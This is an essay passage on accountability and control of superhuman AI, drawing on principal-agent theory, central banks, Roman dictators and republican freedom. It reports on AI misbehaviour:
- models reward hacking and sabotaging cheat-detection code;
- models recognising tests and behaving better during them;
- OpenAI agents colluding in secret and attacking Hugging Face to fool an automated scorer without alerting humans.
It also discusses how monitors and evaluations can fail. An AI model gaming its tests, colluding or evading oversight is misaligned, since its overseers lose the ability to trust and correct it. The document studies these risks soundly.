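In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) reply that principal-agent theory has little relevance to these scenarios. When they asked Christiano, he said he did not expect unusually high rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, save them, and eventually have more influence than people, even while people were getting richer. The worst harm would then happen outside the job, where agency rents don't measure it, just as a worker's agency rent doesn't include the harm she does if she spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer.

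The theory is even less informative about unforeseen accidents, because nearly all the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson repeat an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could model this danger only after thinking of the catalyst. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, and they note that small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results completely.

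Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong's main objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) is that people can't count on their institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson give this objection less weight. They accept that enforcement might fail if AI improved very quickly, but otherwise expect people to stop using systems they can't hold to an agreement. That seems optimistic if people discover the problem only after they have come to depend on the systems.

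Hanson's best reply, in the discussion below Carlier and Davidson's article, is that real principals are constantly surprised by what their agents do. He argues that economists built the theory to explain real cases, so they would have had good reason to add surprises if leaving them out had made the theory fail in many of those cases. He concludes that people who fear AI need to show that its surprises would differ in kind or scale. Hanson denies having called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, and says he only meant that the burden of argument falls on those who think AI is a special case. Carlier and Davidson answer that surprises on a different scale follow fairly naturally if the gap in intelligence is sudden and massive.

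So the disagreement is mostly about whether such a gap will open, which agency theory can't settle. Hanson makes a good case that cleverness alone does not turn ordinary delegation into a disaster. But his infinitely smart agents only choose perfectly from a list of actions that an economist wrote down, and the worry about superintelligence is that it would think of actions no one had listed.

### How legislators control central banks

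Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors, so many countries let a central bank set the rates. The bank's economists know much more about money than most legislators do. Rost uses central banks to show how accountability can work across a bounded asymmetry. Accountability has three parts: people can see what the bank is doing, the bank has to justify itself to someone, and someone can impose consequences.

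The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target, currently 2%. The Bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, and its governor answers questions from a committee of Parliament. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. The government chooses the next governor, and Parliament can change the Bank's task by passing a law.

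Legislators can hold the Bank of England to account without knowing how to set interest rates, because a separate statistics office measures inflation and shoppers can see prices for themselves. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the Bank had clearly missed its target. How far it was to blame was less clear, since the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and in 2024 he reported serious shortcomings, including out-of-date software. The controls were not severe, since the governor kept his job, but the Bank could find an outsider who understood the work as well as its own staff did.

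One part of this system can also fail while others keep working. Until 1994, the Federal Reserve did not announce its interest rate decisions on the day it made them, and traders had to guess them from its behaviour in the markets. But its chairman still had to testify before Congress and needed the president to reappoint him.

### Dictators who went home

Central bankers have no army with which to resist correction, so Rost turns to the dictators of the Roman Republic, who could have resisted it but usually accepted it. In an emergency, a consul, usually on the Senate's advice, could name a dictator with authority over everyone else for up to six months. The dictator was supposed to preserve the constitution and had no right to change it. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm to take the office in 458 BC, rescued a trapped Roman army and resigned after sixteen days. Livy, who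 tells the story, wrote more than 400 years later, so much of it may be legend. But Rome used the office for about three centuries, and its dictators did give their power back.

Rost thinks this worked because a dictator's advantage was limited, his community expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. His soldiers were also citizens with farms of their own. These conditions were gone by 82 BC, when Sulla captured Rome with an army loyal to him personally and became dictator with no time limit. He resigned when he chose to. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him within weeks.

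Roman dictators had much more power than the people who appointed them, but hardly more ability. The senators could tell as well as the dictator whether the emergency was over. The Roman case therefore shows that powerful agents sometimes give power back, but not that they would do so if they were also far more capable than the people they answered to. The six-month limit on a dictator's term might still be a useful model for AI, because people could tell when it had passed without judging the dictator's work. An AI system's authority could likewise end on a fixed date unless people renewed it, although they would need some way to make the system stop and to do without it afterwards.

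### Six conditions for an AI in government

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern AI systems more capable than people, is the sole author of this preprint. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a narrow public task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers, and people have a legal right to suspend or dissolve the system and must periodically renew its authority. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job and tests the arrangement against six conditions.

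| Condition | What it requires | Problem if the asymmetry is radical | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | They cannot follow the reasons | New theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest and direct the system | They have a right to override it but not the practical ability | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system does only what lower levels of government cannot | It does almost everything better, so its task keeps growing | Better institutions |
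| Resilience | Government can carry on if the system fails | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | The system justifies itself and faces consequences | Overseers cannot judge its answers, and it may evade penalties | Technical progress, at least in part |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Technical progress, if a solution exists |

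Rost calls the first four failures structural, because they would occur in any version of the arrangement and get worse as the gap widened. People already know how to think about two of them, subsidiarity and resilience. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder, because existing theories of both assume that citizens can understand the people who govern them well enough to object.

The system's task could grow without anyone breaking a rule. Legislators who saw it do well might vote to give it more work. In a crisis, people might let it exceed its mandate and approve this afterwards because it had helped. Since most public problems are connected, it could often give a good reason to deal with a related one. Limits of this kind are hard to enforce even among humans. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected that a draft law on collective action by workers dealt with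 matters that belonged to the member states. It was the first time enough parliaments had objected to force a formal review. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so for lack of support among national governments, not because the parliaments were right.

Rost anticipates the objection that the result is circular. The six conditions come largely from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand and contest decisions, so a system that nobody can understand seems bound to fail. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for real institutions. For example, central banks largely pass the test of accountability, while sentencing software partly fails the test of legitimacy. These results show that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but they don't fully answer the objection, because the imagined system's failure still follows largely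 from how it is defined. Rost accepts that if better tools could make the system's reasoning readable, the problem of legitimacy would become a technical one.

### Checks that fail together

Rost's most important claim is that radical asymmetry would disable several checks at once. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require people to be able to evaluate what the system does, so all three would fail if people lost that ability. Human institutions can lack one check and still be subject to another. The Federal Reserve, for example, was secretive but still had to answer to a committee.

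A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose three checks each miss a tenth of abuses, independently of one another, as long as the overseers can evaluate the system's actions. Let *e* be the chance that they can evaluate a particular action, and suppose that all three checks miss the abuse if they can't. The chance that an abuse gets past all of them is then

(1 − *e*) + *e* × 0.1³

If *e* is 1, one abuse in a thousand gets through. If *e* is 0.99, about 11 in a thousand do, and if *e* is 0.5, about half do. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would change 0.1³ to 0.1⁴ but would not affect the first term, so once *e* has fallen even slightly, improving people's ability to evaluate prevents more abuse than adding another check.

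The claim applies only to checks that depend on evaluation. A fixed expiry date doesn't depend on it, and neither does a rule that keeps the system away from weapons, though either might fail for other reasons. Rost therefore treats corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience as separate problems. People would also be unlikely to lose the ability to evaluate AI in every area at once. They could probably still tell whether an AI had repaired the roads long after they could no longer judge its advice on a treaty.

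### Several superintelligences

Rost considers only one superintelligence, but concedes that several systems with different goals might change the analysis, especially of resilience and non-domination. If one system failed, another could take its place, and if one tried to exceed its authority, the others might resist.

A principal who doesn't understand its agents' work can also compare several agents with one another, a method economists call yardstick competition. England's water regulator cannot know exactly what it should cost to run a water company, but it can compare companies in different regions and ask why one spends much more than the others. People could likewise give the same task to several AI systems and investigate if one requested far more money or computing power. They could notice the difference without following any system's reasoning.

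This works only if the systems don't coordinate. Water companies that all inflated their costs by the same amount would look equally efficient, and Hanson himself lists easy coordination between agents among the things that make delegation harder. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that using one AI system to supervise another also creates a second agency problem, because the supervisor may have information and goals unknown to the people relying on it. The supervisor also has to be capable enough. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which how accurately one model detected another's hidden side task depended on their relative strength.

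Having several superintelligences would therefore make Rost's problem of resilience easier to solve, and might weaken each system's power over people. It would help less with legitimacy, because citizens who could not follow one system's reasons could not follow a debate among several either. If the systems kept one another in check, human safety would depend on a balance of power that people might be unable to restore if it broke down.

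### Outside evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their work. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk staff have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, which evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need. Anthropic can remove information only in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

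Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects evaluators of its most advanced models to have enough access, independence and freedom to publish. It also expects them to have the expertise to notice when a test fails, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. METR is largely but not fully independent. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR uses the access and computing credits they provide.

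Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Other security professionals in the article welcome the move. METR has only about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A bank examiner also works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

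The difference became visible in November, after METR's separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. When British inflation crosses its threshold, the governor of the Bank of England has to write a public letter to a minister. Anthropic wrote its own policy and also decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up their research. The second reason is a serious one, because publishing everything could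 make the danger worse, but the redactions leave the public dependent on the few people who have seen the evidence.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. It estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve to the results. A simple version gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours as

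1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks that take *h* hours, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do, and in 2026 it began to run short of the former. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which only 31 took humans eight hours or more. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* came to carry a warning that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite".

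METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit thus applied to the old tasks, and METR has gone some way beyond it.

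A model can become too good for a test without being beyond human judgement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, wrote before the update that the old tasks were still hard enough to test models at success rates above 50%. If *k* were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on four-hour tasks, and 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on messy real work than on tests. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

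The time that measuring takes is a more lasting problem. If the length of tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours of human work to 400. Timing three experts on a single task of that length would take 1,200 hours of work, and METR would need many such tasks.

Some of the new tasks test judgement, and people still do better on these. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, evaluators can judge the systems in these areas, so the asymmetry remains limited. But METR's staff could judge the designs only because they knew more about evaluations than the models did.

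Evaluators already use AI to help check AI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that, for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how far the results could be trusted. A model that recognised tests and hid its reasoning could defeat both the tests and the AI reviewer, which is a small version of the joint failure that Rost describes. OpenAI reports in its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. People at OpenAI fill in the checklist, so it would still be a separate safeguard unless the model had deceived them too.

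## The motives of human rulers and of AI systems

People would worry less about an AI system they could not check if they could count on it to want roughly what they want. They have never been able to count on that with human rulers, but they have always known a great deal about them, because rulers have human bodies, come from families, and die. An AI system might share none of these traits, so it matters how much the traits have protected people.

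### What rulers share with their subjects

Human rulers have bodies, so they share some of their subjects' troubles, but only where they live. In the summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly of sewage that members of Parliament could hardly use their rooms beside it. Cholera had been killing Londoners for decades, but Parliament now took only 18 days to pass a law that paid for new sewers. Leopold II of Belgium, by contrast, never set foot in the Congo Free State, which he ruled as his private possession while forced labour, hunger and disease killed huge numbers of people there.

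A tyrant's rule ends when he dies, however secure it was. Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and by the end of that month his successors, who had feared him too, had ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. One case proves little, since the next ruler may be just as bad. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed autocrats with attempts that failed, often by luck. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy when the autocrat died.

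Family ties give other people leverage over a ruler. Medieval lords handed over their children as hostages to guarantee agreements, which made sense only because people expected a father to fear losing his son. The threat did not always work. In 1152 King Stephen of England threatened to hang the young son of a rebel, John Marshal, who reportedly replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill the boy.

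Rulers also want people to think well of them. In a dialogue by the Greek writer Xenophon, the tyrant Hiero complains that he can't enjoy praise from people who are afraid of him, and a poet advises him to earn their affection by treating them better. Some rulers also feel remorse. After the Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in the third century BC, he expressed regret in an inscription for the 100,000 people killed there. But he kept Kalinga, and he left that inscription out of the ones he put up there.

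### Slavery and genocide

None of these restraints prevented American slavery. Slaveholders lived beside the people they owned and often had children with them. A Virginia law of 1662 gave a child the status of its mother, so a man could own and sell his own son. Patrick Henry, a leader of the American Revolution, admitted in a letter of 1773 that slavery was wrong and that he kept slaves because living without them would be inconvenient. Slaveholders also used the feelings they shared with enslaved people to control them, for example by threatening to sell a mother's child.

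The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) studies a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews at the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. The commander, in tears, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward at once. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it, and many of the others were badly shaken. Their superiors then left more of the killing to auxiliaries and death camps, which reduced the strain on the men and let the murder continue.

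Shared human nature has been a poor guarantee against atrocity. It led some people to refuse to take part, hide victims or later campaign for change, and mortality limited every tyrant's rule to a single lifetime. But human nature is also the source of some motives for cruelty, such as revenge, envy and the pleasure of humiliating someone. An AI system without human feelings might lack those motives too.

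### Why AI motives could be stranger than a tyrant's

In this comparison, a motive is a lasting tendency to choose actions that lead to a certain result, whether or not the system feels anything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call it a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. Developers train AI systems to pursue complicated strategies, and these can work even if the system isn't conscious.

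In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) thinks the most succinct argument for AI risk is that AI systems more powerful than humans would be like a second advanced species, which is scary. The argument is incomplete, since the second species might be friendly. In another essay, Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent 13 summers among the bears of Alaska and regarded them as friends until one killed him in 2003. Werner Herzog, who directed the film *Grizzly Man* about him, saw only indifference in the bears' faces. Carlsmith takes seriously both the idea of being gentle towards creatures unlike ourselves, including AI systems, and the risk that they will kill us.

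An AI system could do great harm through indifference alone, as people did to gorillas by clearing their forests. Human rulers have a reason to keep Earth habitable, because they need breathable air and fertile soil themselves. Computers don't need either, only electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an AI system that could maintain its own hardware would lose nothing it needed if people could no longer live on Earth.

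An AI ruler, unlike a king, would not have to die. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. At present, companies replace their leading models every few months, so AI models have successors much sooner than kings do. But a successor may inherit its predecessor's motives without anyone noticing. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it came to favour owls too, and the same method could pass on misaligned behaviour. This worked only when both models came from the same original model, as successive versions sometimes do.

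Copies would also share any flaw in their motives. Suppose 1% of people would abuse great power, and 1% of AI training runs produce a model that would. Among 1,000 officials chosen at random, about ten would be bad, and the other 990 could stop them. If the officials were 1,000 copies of one AI model, the average number of bad officials would still be ten, but there would be a 99% chance that none was bad and a 1% chance that all were, leaving no good officials to stop them. Amodei expects a weaker version of this problem even between different companies' models, because the companies train them in similar ways.

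Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and do it. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and a system might reach them without acting on them. Patrick Henry, for example, condemned slavery but continued to own slaves.

The contrast with humans can be exaggerated, though. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks "Who isn't a paperclipper?" If a small difference in values becomes disastrous once someone pursues those values to the limit, a neighbour with slightly different values would be dangerous too. People may have been able to live with each other's values largely because nobody had the power to remake the whole world.

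### Why they could be more familiar

A language model first learns to predict a large amount of human writing. Amodei argues that this makes it less plausible that an AI would relentlessly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it creates a new goal. An AI system might therefore be more like a person than a bear is, even though it has no body.

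Amodei worries that a model trained on human writing could learn how to behave from science fiction in which AI systems rebel, or conclude that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals. It might also simply enjoy power, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. He compares the risk to raising children, most of whom learn not to hurt others, though a few become dangerous because of their brains, experiences or surroundings. He thinks misalignment is a real risk, though first principles don't show it to be inevitable or even probable.

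In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability, up to the level of his "country of geniuses." Evidence about the motives of today's models may not apply to systems far beyond that level. If those systems learned mostly from trial and error on difficult tasks, their habits might depend more on what was rewarded, and less on human writing, than those of today's models.

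### Small lessons that spread

Experiments since 2025 have shown that a little training on one task can change how a model responds on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for computer code and received code with security holes, with no warning about them. They then asked it about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a set of eight such questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of which recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers.

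Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become malicious. The effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about the character of whoever wrote it.

Other researchers got similar results by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern of activity inside affected models that was also strong when a model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. They could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adjusting this pattern, and training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

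In these experiments the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, but a developer's ordinary training can also cause the problem. Amodei describes an experiment in which Claude was able to cheat on real training tasks, although its instructions told it not to. After cheating, the model behaved as if it had decided it was a "bad person" and did other destructive things. Anthropic's paper on the experiment reports that in 12% of attempts the model tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. The remedy was to tell the model that it was welcome to cheat, because this would help the company understand its training tasks. The model still cheated, but it mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways.

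Answers in a chat are weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, and Betley and colleagues had picked questions that brought out the effect. The results still suggest both a similarity and a difference between models and humans. The models' bad behaviour looked human because it resembled a stock villain's. But an employee who learns to cut corners at work does not usually start recommending the enslavement of humanity. Human character is harder than a model's to improve or to ruin by accident.

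### What drove the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

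The agents' main motive seems to have been to pass the test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face's systems hoping to find information about this scorer that would help them get past it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

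METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted access or infrastructure that might be useful later. The last motive illustrates, on a small scale, the argument that resources help with almost any goal. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

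Some agents also behaved generously towards each other. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and several volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. One gave up a large remaining budget after others urged it to, reasoning, "Sacrifice rational." Self-preservation makes human conspirators hard to organise, but it was much less of a problem among these agents.

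Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR describes one that refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued in other ways, and a third vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher because it considered this manipulative. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Conformity had also kept many of Browning's policemen shooting. None of the agents METR studied alerted a human, and at most six considered doing so.

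On this evidence, the agents resembled students who cheat in an exam and are loyal to their classmates. But students cheat to get a degree and a job, while a good score had no known benefit for these agents after their runs ended. Training that rewards high scores is the obvious explanation, but METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, work that could take weeks or months. Agents' written reasoning may also not fully reveal their motives. One investigator, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls the incident "a major warning shot".

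### Designing and testing a ruler

People have tried to shape the motives of future rulers before. The philosopher Seneca tutored Nero and wrote him an essay on mercy soon after Nero became emperor of Rome in AD 54. About ten years later, Nero ordered Seneca to kill himself. A tutor can teach a prince only once, so he can never find out how the prince would have turned out with different lessons.

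AI developers have much better tools for shaping and checking a model's motives than people have had for a ruler's. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which explains the values it wants the model to have and the reasons for them, instead of only listing rules. Amodei expects this approach to hold up better in situations nobody foresaw, and his goal for 2026 was a model that almost never violates the constitution's spirit. If a model turns out badly, its developers can change the training and try again. They can also test it in many invented situations, changing one detail at a time to see its effect, and they can learn something about all the copies by testing one.

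Developers can look inside a model as well. Amodei says Anthropic can identify tens of millions of features in Claude, which are patterns of activity that correspond to ideas people understand, and can activate some of them to change its behavior. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that is about to break. No human ruler has been inspected this way before taking office.

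These tools favour whoever holds them, and Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's.

Developers have begun to publish their conclusions. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals in its models, but did find some misalignment that depended on the situation. It based its case partly on the difficulty researchers have when they deliberately try to build a subtly misaligned model. Anthropic also let METR read an unredacted version of a related report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence mostly clearly presented but in need of more analysis in places. Anthropic's next report, 186 pages long and published in August, set out a more formal model of how misalignment could cause a catastrophe in high-stakes settings, according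 to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of its disclosures "rather alarming" but was moderately reassured overall, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

The attack on Hugging Face makes the lack of a coherent bad goal less reassuring. The agents involved came from another company, but they did serious damage without any apparent plan beyond their test.

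### Systems that recognise a test

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly, and the rate at which it secretly broke them fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness improved its behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

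An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that would make it misbehave in one situation out of a hundred. It passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving once. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, then only the tests it fails to recognise provide any evidence. When it recognises a share *r* of them, the chance that it has the flaw is still

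0.1 × 0.99^*n* / (0.1 × 0.99^*n* + 0.9), where *n* = 1,000 × (1 − *r*)

| Share of tests the system recognises | Tests that provide evidence | Remaining chance of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.07% |
| 90% | 100 | 3.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 9.1% |
| All | 0 | 10% |

Tests remain very useful if the system fails to recognise half of them as tests, and become nearly worthless only when it recognises almost all of them. To reduce the problem, developers can base tests on real work, monitor systems after release, and alter a model's belief that it is being tested, as Anthropic did. Systems can also misbehave when they know they are being tested, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did to get a better score. Those agents spent much effort deceiving an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from humans.

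Human candidates for power also know when others are judging them. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote of the emperor Galba, who reigned for seven months, that everyone would have thought him fit to rule if he had never ruled. Developers can test an AI system in simulated positions of power many times, which Galba's contemporaries could not do with him. But they can only simulate supreme power, and a system capable of taking such power would be unusually good at recognising the simulation. They could instead give it real authority gradually and watch what it does, though its behaviour with a little power might be a poor guide to how it would act once nobody could take that power away.

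## Freedom under a benevolent superior

Suppose developers solved these problems and built a superintelligence that would always care about people and would interfere in their lives only to help them. People would be healthier, richer and safer, but some philosophers think they would still have lost their freedom.

### The kind master

A Roman slave with an easy-going master might choose his own work, keep what he earned and never be whipped. Roman writers still did not call him free, because he lived this way only with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) treats the relation between this slave and his *dominus*, or master, as the clearest example of lacking freedom.

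For Pettit, interference includes removing or penalizing one of a person's options, deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A power to interfere in trivial matters is not very important, so he concentrates on basic liberties such as speaking, moving house and meeting other people. He thinks people have enough protection in these liberties if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

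Interference can also occur without domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because he set the terms. If she decided for herself how long to keep the key, she would dominate him, even if she was thinking only of his health.

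Some critics of the republican theory think the only trouble with a kind master is the risk that he will turn cruel. That risk explains a good deal, since a 1% chance in any one year adds up to about 18% over 20 years, and to about 87% over the 200 years that an AI might rule. But if the risk were negligible, someone who cares only about interference would have no complaint, whereas Pettit thinks the slave would still be living under another's power.

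### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were devoted owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates the argument in three premises:

1. People should want to be free.
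2. If people should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If people should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. The first premise seems hard to deny, and the second follows from Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of domination. The third needs more defence, because a friendly AI might seem too different from a master to count as one.

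Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered with people only when this was in their interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge its use and, as a last resort, stop it.

The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow thinks this is better but not enough, because a government has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that it must justify what it does and that citizens can overthrow it if its reasons fail to convince them. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it, so it would keep listening to people only as long as it chose to.

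Developers might even guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions severely, but he thinks people would still be at the AI's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a system with that limit would be an agent. Fixed motives would also make any mistake in the original design permanent.

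Sparrow concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. But his third premise depends on the AI being beyond human control, so the argument does not apply to a very capable system that people could still overrule and switch off. He also allows that people might sometimes be right to agree to become pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. This concession is larger than it looks, because a parent whose child had leukaemia might give up a good deal of freedom for a cure.

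### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests the argument by putting God in the place of the AI. He assumes only that God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, and could intervene in human affairs but might never do so. All of Sparrow's reasons then apply. God could interfere at will, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. This will surprise people who want God to exist, including some who do not believe he does.

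Such people have to give up one of the premises, and Luck gives up the first. He thinks people should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as they can be while something exists that would interfere with them if, and only if, interfering was right. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every other advanced civilisation in the galaxy. An AI that could not act against human interests would let this happen. Luck thinks the future would be better with an AI that could act against those interests and would prevent the attack, even though it would dominate people. He also points to parents' power over their children, which the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues nobody could abolish without depriving the children of care and intimacy.

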